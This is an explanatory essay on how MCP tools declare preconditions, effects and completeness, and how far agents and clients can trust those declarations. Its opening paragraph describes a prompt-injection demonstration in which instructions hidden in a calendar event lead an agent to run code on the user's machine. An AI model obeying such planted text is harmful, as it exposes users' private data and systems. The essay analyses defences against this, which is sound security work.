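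The interest in labelling data comes from an attack that no single tool's definition could reveal. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send messages out. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server and could act on the instructions with another tool, which ran code on the user's machine. Each tool worked as intended, but a client with suitable labels could notice when one session combined all three abilities and ask for approval from then on.

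The hints also require a publisher to choose a single value to cover every possible call. A file tool that can both read and delete must be marked destructive even when an agent only wants to read. Under SEP-1862, called Tool Resolution, the client would send the server the proposed arguments and receive annotations for that particular call. This matters for preconditions and effects because the server has access to information that no published schema can contain. It could return "destructive" for P17's warfarin, where an earlier order exists, and "not destructive" for a drug that the patient has never taken. The client would have to make an extra request before the call, and the response would still be limited to the four hints unless someone extended them.

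### The Interest Group and its test questions

A Tool Annotations Interest Group now discusses these ideas together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI, and other members from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The group's agenda keeps SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 but not the three single hints, and adds Tool Resolution and a proposal on model preferences for tools. The group is also considering whether annotations should be able to change between calls, whether results should have them, and whether MCP needs a few well-defined hints or a larger vocabulary that others can extend.

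The interest group can only make recommendations. A proposal normally needs a working group as its sponsor, so the interest group would have to set one up. Annotations are also outside the five priority areas in the roadmap that Model Context Protocol published after the July release, so proposals for them wait longer for review. Delimarsky and Soria Parra write that changes must normally be final two and a half months before a release. The deadline for the revision due on 30 March 2027 is therefore mid-January, and new annotations look unlikely before the following release in September.

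The March post offered the group five tentative questions to ask of any new annotation:

1. What will a client do differently because of it?
2. Is it useful only if the client trusts the server?
3. Could the publisher put it in `_meta`, the container for additional metadata, instead?
4. Does it help a client reason about tools in combination?
5. Is it a hint, which can be useful even if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which something else has to enforce?

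The opening question comes from an objection that Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, made to an early draft of what became SEP-1984. Hefner could not see "exactly how a client would behave differently when presented with these annotations". The post's rule of thumb, drawn from this objection, is that a field probably doesn't belong in the protocol if it doesn't change what a client does.

The rule is good for keeping out unnecessary details, and several of the facts missing from the pharmacy catalogue would satisfy it. A client could compare a price with the user's spending limit. If the catalogue gave a cancellation deadline, the client could let the order go ahead and offer an "undo" button. A precondition such as "a prescriber has approved this dose" fits the rule less well, because a client can act on it only if it can find out about the approval, though it could at least ask the user.

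A coverage statement seems to fail this rule because it wouldn't change what the client does. If `find_interactions` declared that its database excludes herbal remedies, the client would send the same call and show the same boxes, but the model would not tell the patient that the combination is safe. Today a publisher should put that statement in the description, where text for the model arguably belongs. But a client could also attach it to every empty result, when the model is most likely to misread it, so the rule is too narrow if it counts only confirmations, warnings and retries as client behaviour. The statement would also be fairly trustworthy, since a server has little to gain by falsely admitting that its records are incomplete.

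A company that runs both the server and the client can already try this by adding its own key to `_meta`, which the post recommends for testing an idea before proposing it. The experiment can show whether the information helps, though other companies' clients would ignore the key.

### Two Internet-Drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, lets individuals post working documents called Internet-Drafts. These drafts are not standards, and they expire within six months. Two from mid-2026 deal with what a tool's publisher should declare. Each has a single author and expires in the first days of January 2027.

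In *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, Gaikwad (2026) advises developers of web services. This matters for MCP because many MCP servers are converted automatically from an existing service's description, so anything missing from that description will be missing from the tool. Gaikwad's main principle is to replace prose with signals that software can act on, since models follow sentences like "try again later" inconsistently. For example, a server that is too busy should return an error with a `retryable` field and the number of seconds to wait.

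For side effects, though, Gaikwad recommends describing them in prose. He contrasts "Updates a user" with a description that limits the operation to changing an email address, names the operation to use for other changes, and adds that the call sends a verification email. He says developers should state every side effect and, if an operation works only when a record is in a certain state, document the states and the possible transitions between them. These details are easy to omit. In Gaikwad's own sample MCP server, the tool `create_task` has the description "Create a task in a project", and only the surrounding text explains that a full description would also mention the notice sent to the assignee.

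Two of the other mechanisms would help with `submit_prescription`. One is an *idempotency key*, an identifier the caller creates for each intended action. If the connection drops, the agent repeats the order with the same key, and the server returns the original order instead of creating a second one. Next month's order for the same drug and dose gets a new key, so the server treats it as a new order.

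The other is a fixed format for a preview, or dry run. In Gaikwad's example, a client asks what would happen if it archived a project. According to the reply, the status would change from active to archived, 14 tasks would close, 6 people would be notified, and the action is reversible. The example doesn't include instructions for reversing the action or a deadline for doing so.

Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, calls a tool *bounded* if schemas fully describe its inputs, results and errors, so that a program can check whether a call or reply conforms without using a language model. A currency converter could be bounded, but a tool that answers questions in free text could not. Today both can have the same kind of MCP definition. Pelov doesn't propose a mechanism for telling them apart, but lists questions for the IETF community, including who would vouch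 for a tool's declarations and how a client would notice if they changed.

Pelov also points out that a client can't tell whether missing information doesn't apply or just wasn't stated. MCP already has this problem with preconditions. Adding fields won't solve it unless publishers can also enter an explicit "none".

Pelov's argument about errors also matters for preconditions. MCP has no field for the errors a tool can return. If it had one, the publisher of `submit_prescription` might list codes such as `PATIENT_UNKNOWN`, `DOSE_NOT_APPROVED` and `NO_PREVIOUS_ORDER`, and an agent could infer from them which conditions the server checks. Developers need such codes anyway to write the server, so listing them would take less work than writing a separate list of preconditions. The codes would still leave out conditions that only the caller can check.

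### Agent cards

An agent card in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives an agent's name, provider, address and login requirements, followed by a list of skills. An invented pharmacy agent could describe one of its skills like this:

```json
{
  "id": "order-prescription",
  "name": "Order a prescription",
  "description": "Orders a prescribed drug for a patient.",
  "tags": ["pharmacy", "prescriptions"],
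  "examples": ["Order 5 mg warfarin tablets for patient P17"],
  "inputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "outputModes": ["application/json"]
}
```

A card has a standard field for sample requests, which an MCP tool definition lacks, and it lists login requirements, which are one kind of precondition. But a skill has no schema for its arguments, because the caller writes a message in ordinary language, and it has no equivalent of the four hints. A2A relies on conversation to supply the missing information. A pharmacy agent that receives an order can ask whether anyone has approved the dose, and A2A has a task status for work that is waiting for more input. This helps only after the caller has chosen the pharmacy agent, and only with the conditions that agent asks about.

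The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has something similar for servers. Its Server Cards extension, which the protocol's index lists as final, is part of an effort to let clients learn about a server without connecting to it.

### The approaches compared

The table shows where each approach would put the information an agent needs. Pelov's draft defines no format, so its column shows what a bounded tool would declare.

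| | MCP's four hints | SEP-1913 | Gaikwad's draft | Pelov's draft | A2A agent card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preconditions** | None | None | Prose, including valid states | Those implied by error codes | Login requirements, otherwise prose |
| **Effects** | Change, destruction, outside contact | Severity, destinations of data | Prose and a preview | Side effects of a failed call | Prose |
| **Reversibility** | None | At most through severity | Yes or no, in the preview | None | None |
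| **Cost** | None | None | None | None | None |
| **Completeness** | None | Origin of the data | A marker for further pages | None | None |
| **Vocabulary** | None | Classes of sensitive data | Consistent terms across the service | Complete schemas | The publisher's own tags |

"None" means that there is no dedicated field, and a publisher can still write the information in the description text.

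The cost row is surprising because a price is easy to state and a client could easily use it. Part of the reason may be that prices depend on the arguments. An MCP server can prompt the user to confirm an amount during a call, but that doesn't let an agent compare the prices of two tools before calling either.

Current standards and proposals add almost nothing about completeness either. Gaikwad's marker for further pages would keep an agent from mistaking the first five calendar events for the whole list, but it wouldn't show whether the full list covers everything it is supposed to. WSMO had a property for coverage in 2005, and OWL-S had preconditions and effects in 2004, so the newer proposals are not simply rebuilding the old standards. Most of the new work concerns data security and safe retries, which developers have already had problems with.

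### Do declared fields reach the model?

An MCP server usually connects to a model through an *agent framework*, a library that converts MCP messages into the form the model's provider accepts. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) tested in October what this conversion does to a tool's result, which can contain text, a separate structured object and an error flag. Patodiya wrote 18 sample results, passed them through each of four frameworks, and recorded what remained in the object for the developer's code and in the data prepared for the model. Four of the samples tested whether the frameworks preserved the structured object, or its absence, in a separate place.

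| Framework | Intact for the developer's code | Intact in the data for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| LangChain MCP Adapters | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Error flags could also disappear. OpenAI's framework kept the flag for the developer's code but left no usable sign of it in the data for the model. Thirteen sample results, spanning structured values, errors and richer content such as images and links, came through intact in at least one framework but not in another.

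These scores understate how well the frameworks preserve information for a language model, because Patodiya counted a structured value as lost if it survived only as text, which a model can read. A simple program that could also search the text recovered the right answer in 74 of 96 places, up from 49 without the text. It also returned five wrong values, and nine values for fields that the original result didn't contain. One sample had a structured object with the decision "deny" and accompanying text with the decision "allow". With OpenAI's default settings, a program reading the data meant for the model got "allow". The study used deliberately awkward samples, ran all four frameworks on the previous revision of MCP, and didn't test a model, so it can't show how often an agent would go wrong.

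A June 2026 survey of client code, *Structured Content vs Content*, found the same inconsistency in finished products. Ten clients never pass the structured object to the model, four pass the object but drop the text, and four pass both. Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that server developers cannot know which form a client will give the model, and they list a single clear rule among their aims.

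Suppose the publisher of `find_interactions` adds the field `"covers_herbal": false` to the structured result but leaves the text as "No interactions found." In the ten clients, the model would get the misleading text without the field that corrects it. Until the MCP specification settles this, the publisher should put the warning in both the text and the structured result.

The two studies show that a field can be valid and correctly filled in but still never reach the model. Neither looked at tool definitions, so they don't show what frameworks do with annotations. Description text is the safer place for anything the model must know, since clients have to show the model some account of what a tool does.

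### What richer fields would cost

If a publisher added five sentences of about 20 tokens each to every tool, a server with a hundred tools would use another 10,000 tokens of context before the user asked for anything. The roadmap says that existing definitions already use too much context, and that models tend to make worse choices from longer lists of tools. It proposes *progressive discovery*, in which a server first offers a small entry point and reveals more of its catalogue as the conversation narrows.

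Fields that only the client uses needn't take up space in the model's context. For example, a client can leave the price and cancellation deadline of `submit_prescription` out of the context and read them only when it has to show a confirmation box. As a rough split, a tool definition can put yes-or-no values, prices and dates in fields for the client, and preconditions and coverage in prose for the model.

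The harder limit is how much effort tool developers will put into describing their tools. MCP's maintainers publish an example server, called Everything, to demonstrate the protocol's features. In January, olaservo (2026) pointed out in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* that only one of the server's 18 tools had annotations. The maintainers merged the correction on 17 May, more than a year after annotations had entered the specification. If it took that long to fill in four yes-or-no values in the project's own reference code, a form with ten fields would stay mostly blank elsewhere.

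Most tools don't need all ten fields. A calculator needs none of them, and a search tool mainly needs a statement of what it covers. All ten are worth filling in only for tools that spend money, send messages or change important records, and the developers of those tools presumably already know what to write. For `find_interactions`, the most valuable addition would be one sentence: "Covers prescription drugs only, as of 1 November 2026; an empty list does not mean that a combination is safe."

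## Can an agent rely on what a tool declares?

Suppose the publisher of `find_interactions` adds that sentence about coverage, and the publisher of `submit_prescription` writes "Sends an order to the pharmacy after the prescriber has confirmed the dose." An agent has much more information for judging both tools, provided the text is true.

A description can mislead an agent by leaving something out, such as the insurer's bill. It can also be false, for example if it describes a confirmation step that the developer planned but never built, or one that a later version of the code dropped.

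An agent can guard against omissions by assuming the worst about anything a tool's description doesn't mention. This doesn't work for false statements, because they give the agent a reason to drop that assumption. An outdated statement looks the same to the agent as any other false one, but it needs a different remedy because it would have passed a check on the day it was published.

### What counts as an inconsistency

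In June 2026, Shi and colleagues published a study of how often MCP descriptions and code disagree. They define description-code inconsistency (DCI) for a tool *T* as follows:

```
DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

Φ is what the tool does, and Ψ is its effects on the surroundings. "Claim" marks what a reader would gather from the definition, and "act" marks what the code actually does. ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in".

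A tool's description must match its functionality exactly, so overstating or understating what the tool does is an inconsistency. An undeclared effect is also an inconsistency, but a warning about an effect that never happens is not. This is sensible, since a needless warning usually does less harm than a missing one. But a publisher could satisfy the rule on effects by declaring that a tool may change anything and contact anyone, which would be useless to an agent.

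The study divides inconsistencies into four functional mismatches and three undeclared side effects, with a file search as the running example.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
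| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Also gives every user full access to the folder |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the query to a remote server |

The weather tool has an undeclared state mutation because it saves the city and updates the user's profile. Its report to an analytics service is also data leakage if a city name counts as sensitive.

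Ambiguity fits awkwardly in this list, because a tool that searches local files does process them. The definition also has no term for preconditions or completeness. If `submit_prescription` needs an approval that its description doesn't mention, or `find_interactions` doesn't cover herbal remedies, the study's formula doesn't count either as a separate kind of fault.

### Asking the question in both directions

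Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, that compares each description with the code in four steps:

1. It finds the tool's definition in the source code and collects the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It follows calls to the project's other functions to a depth of three, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions.
2. It gives the description and the code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asks whether they are consistent.
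3. In a separate query, it asks the same model whether they are *in*consistent.
4. If the two answers agree, including on the type of fault, it accepts them. Otherwise, it shows the model both explanations and asks for a final decision, with an instruction to disregard trivial details.

The direction of the question mattered a great deal. The researchers labelled 400 real pairs by hand and compared the model's answers with their labels. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent pairs that the checker flagged.

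| Question to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Given the same evidence, the model missed more than half of the faults when asked to confirm that a description was right, and raised many false alarms when asked to find faults. Its two answers differed in 153 of the 400 cases. A developer who asks a model "Does this description match the code?" and gets a yes therefore has only weak evidence that it does.

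### What the checker found

The checker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) from 2,214 servers written in Python. But 2,170 of the tools had no description to compare. Among the 17,030 with descriptions, it flagged 11.2%. It flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4% of the flagged tools. The other three types of functional mismatch made up 39.8%, and undeclared side effects made up 24.8%. Each tool counts only under its main type, so the share with an undeclared side effect may be higher than 24.8%.

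Some cases are worse than the file search examples. One tool submits orders to a trading exchange. According to its description, "a confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. Another tool is described as converting a local PDF file, but it uploads the file to an outside service. A third is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates.

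The faults cluster by server. The 8.3% of servers with three or more flagged tools had 60.3% of all flagged tools, and tools on the same server tended to have the same type of fault. Shi and colleagues suggest shared templates and habits as one reason. An agent that catches one false description on a server should therefore be more suspicious of the server's other tools.

The study gives no rate for descriptions that became outdated, because it examined only one version of each server. Running the checker on earlier versions could show which descriptions were once true. Some publishers misdescribe their tools deliberately, and the study counts these cases together with honest mistakes.

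### How much to trust the checker

The recall of 97.5% is too flattering for ordinary use. Half of the 400 pairs were ones the checker had flagged and half were ones it had passed, whereas in the full collection it passed about 89%. Missed faults are therefore underrepresented in the test. The researchers found 5 inconsistent pairs among the 200 that had passed, or 2.5%. Applying the test's error rates to the whole collection gives:

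```
correctly flagged:   1,907 × 0.960  ≈ 1,831
missed:             15,123 × 0.025  ≈   378
recall:              1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%
```

This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases. It implies that the true rate of inconsistency is nearer 13% than 11.2%. Somebody choosing a tool therefore faces about a 13% chance that it is inconsistent, or 2.5% if they know it has passed the check.

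The comparison with rival scanners is also less impressive than it looks. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent pairs in the test, while the researchers' reconstruction of its closest competitor found 90. But 192 of those pairs were in the test because DCIChecker had flagged them, so it was bound to score well. A second test is fairer because the researchers planted faults in 280 pairs. DCIChecker found 263 of them and the reconstruction found 112. DCIChecker was weakest on ambiguous descriptions, where it found 26 of 40.

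Using a language model to judge code has other limits. The model has to decide what a vague sentence implies and whether an extra action is worth mentioning, and reasonable people would disagree about some of those cases. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a related scanner that uses a model to look for security flaws in tool code, with a precision between 77% and 89%. That is a different task, but it is a reason not to expect 96% everywhere. A model also can't judge code it doesn't have, such as the pharmacy's own system behind `submit_prescription`.

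### The dispute over hints

Publishers also make mistakes in the annotations, which a client can act on without a model reading the description. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, about 5.4% of the destructive tools in the main sample were annotated as read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including tools that the study's automatic search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%. Some of these annotations may be defensible, because the study counts sending a message as destructive, while MCP's documentation distinguishes destructive changes from purely additive ones.

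MCP's designers argued about this problem before annotations were added to the specification. According to Model Context Protocol's March post, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and held that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. Hosmer had written the proposal to add annotations, according to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), so he was not objecting to annotations as such.

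As a compromise, the specification calls all the annotations hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much to rely on them.

A careful client loses nothing by applying Hosmer's rule to the four behavioural hints, because the hints could only make it less careful than the defaults do. The rule would be too strict for a declared limitation, such as a database's exclusion of herbal remedies, because a client can reasonably accept a warning from anyone and needs some reason only to accept a reassurance.

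The compromise is weak because most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. Installing a server shows at most that the user thinks its publisher is honest, and even honest developers forget to update descriptions. A client can't rely on the server's name either. *mcp types*, a documentation page for the Model Context Protocol's official Python library, describes the identity a server attaches to its results as "self-reported and unverified".

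Wrong hints currently do little damage because few clients use them. *When Neither Side Confirms* traced what 41 open-source applications and agent libraries do by default before an ordinary tool call. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Seven of those 39 asked the user before ordinary calls regardless of the marking, and most of the others never asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI was the only one that used annotations to determine whether to ask.

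The study also estimated the effect of every client asking for human approval before calling any tool not declared harmless. Across its pairings of 25 applications with destructive tools, the share of calls that would run without enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining 5.4% are calls to destructive tools whose hints declare them harmless, so the accuracy of the hints will matter much more if clients start using them as intended.

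### Labels and locks

The March post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which is enforced. *Contract2Tool* uses "contract" more loosely, for a description that might be wrong. The post argues that if a declaration is useful only when it is true, it belongs in the systems that control access or run the code.

If `readOnlyHint` is set to true on `find_interactions`, the client skips the confirmation box, but the tool's code can still change the database. A developer can enforce the limit by giving the tool a database account that can only read. If someone later adds a line that writes to the database, the database rejects the write, whatever the tool's definition contains. Model Context Protocol similarly warns developers that the field marking whether different users may share a cached reply is "a label, not a lock".

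A server can enforce preconditions in the same way. "Submit only approved doses" is a hint to the model, but a pharmacy server can make it a contract by looking up the approval and rejecting any order without one. The trading tool was described as having a lock, but its code had none.

### Remedies for a false statement about an effect

Payne and colleagues acknowledge that publishers can make false declarations, by accident or on purpose, and that the agent may never notice. They call for signatures, third-party certification and ways to detect drift, a growing gap between what a publisher declared and how the system now works. Shi and colleagues add checks when a tool is registered and limits on what it can do.

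| Remedy | Effects | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Check at registration | Finds undeclared effects in code that the registry can read or run | Finds limits on results, but not missing records |
| Signed statement | Shows who made the claim | Shows who made the claim |
| Third-party certification | Can also examine private systems | Can compare the records with another source |
| Drift detection | Finds changes in code or behaviour | Finds some outdated or missing records |
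| Enforced permissions | Prevent effects within their reach | No help |

A registry could run something like DCIChecker before it lists a server. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that registries inspect source code to confirm that tools declared read-only don't write anything and tools declared closed don't make outside network calls. Stacklok is a vendor with an interest in this kind of vetting, but the idea is sound for code the registry can inspect.

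Reading the code is not always enough, though, because some of what a program does depends on data it receives only when it runs. A test run shows only the effects that its inputs trigger. If the pharmacy bills an insurer only for insured patients, a test with an uninsured patient will find no bill. A registry should therefore both read a server's code and observe the server as it runs, as the scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) does.

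A digital signature proves who published a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. Signatures are mainly useful for tying a check to the exact thing that was checked. If a certifier signs the description together with a fingerprint of the code, the certificate no longer matches if a developer changes either one. This works for software that the user downloads. When the server runs on the publisher's computers, the client can't compute the fingerprint and has to trust the publisher about which version is running.

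An independent certifier can check more of what a hosted service does than an ordinary caller can, if the publisher grants access. It could submit a test order to the pharmacy's system and then look at the old prescription and the billing records. Somebody would have to pay for this, so it seems realistic mainly for tools that move money or affect people's health.

A certificate can also become outdated when the tool's code changes, so the simplest precaution is to repeat the check after each change. In Python servers, the description often comes from a comment inside the tool's function, so a developer sees both at once, but nothing forces the developer to update them together. Even if the developer corrects the description promptly, the correction can reach the agent late, because clients keep copies of tool lists. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal that introduced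 expiry times for those copies, calls the time "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", and servers may change the list before a copy expires.

Watching the MCP server's code doesn't reveal changes in other systems. If the pharmacy's system starts billing insurers in January, the server's description may become false without any change to its code. To catch that, someone also has to repeat the test orders.

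Permissions can limit a tool's effects even if its description is wrong. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, they ensure that Ψ_act ⊆ Ψ_allowed, meaning that the tool's actual effects stay within what the user or operator permits. If the client permits only the declared effects, it blocks any undeclared ones that the permission system can control. For example, a weather tool that may contact only the weather service and may not write to the disk can't store the requested city or send it to an analytics company.

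How far this protects the user depends on where the effect happens. The same restriction can't stop the weather service itself from keeping the query. `submit_prescription` has to send the patient's details to the pharmacy to work, and once they arrive, the client has no control over the old prescription or the insurer's bill. The pharmacy could offer a separate permission for replacing existing orders, and the agent could then connect without that permission. Permissions also can't make a tool do what its publisher promised, because a tool can fail to get an order to the pharmacy without breaking any restriction.

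### Checking a claim of completeness

To establish epistemic trust in a knowledge graph, Payne and colleagues suggest external certification or a run-time check to confirm that it is free of contradictions, but they rely on the publisher's statement about whether it is complete. The difference makes sense because a program can find contradictions by examining the graph but can't detect missing records that way.

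Reading a tool's code can sometimes disprove a claim that its results are complete. For example, the code may show that a calendar search stops after five events, so its list may be cut short. Code can also support a claim of completeness when the tool searches a system that is itself the authority on the subject. A tool that searches an entire official company register and returns every match gives a complete answer. The database behind `find_interactions` doesn't determine which interactions occur in the body, so even correct code would leave out the interactions the database lacks.

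A certifier could still test a narrower claim, such as "includes every interaction in this reference work as of 1 November 2026". With access to both sources, it could compare them entry by entry. If that takes too long, it could look up a random sample. Let *m* be the share of entries missing from the database and *n* the number of entries in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the missing ones is about:

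```
(1 − m)^n
```

If 1% of the entries are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of the missing ones. A sample of 300 with none missing is therefore good evidence that less than 1% are missing overall. A single missing entry is enough to refute a claim that the list is complete.

But that average can hide a gap that matters to the agent. Suppose the reference work has 20,000 entries, 40 of them about herbal remedies, and the database lacks those 40 and nothing else. It is missing 0.2% of the entries, so it has about a 55% chance of passing the test. Yet it would return an empty list for every one of those herbal remedies. The certifier should test herbal remedies separately, and since there are only 40 entries, it could check them all.
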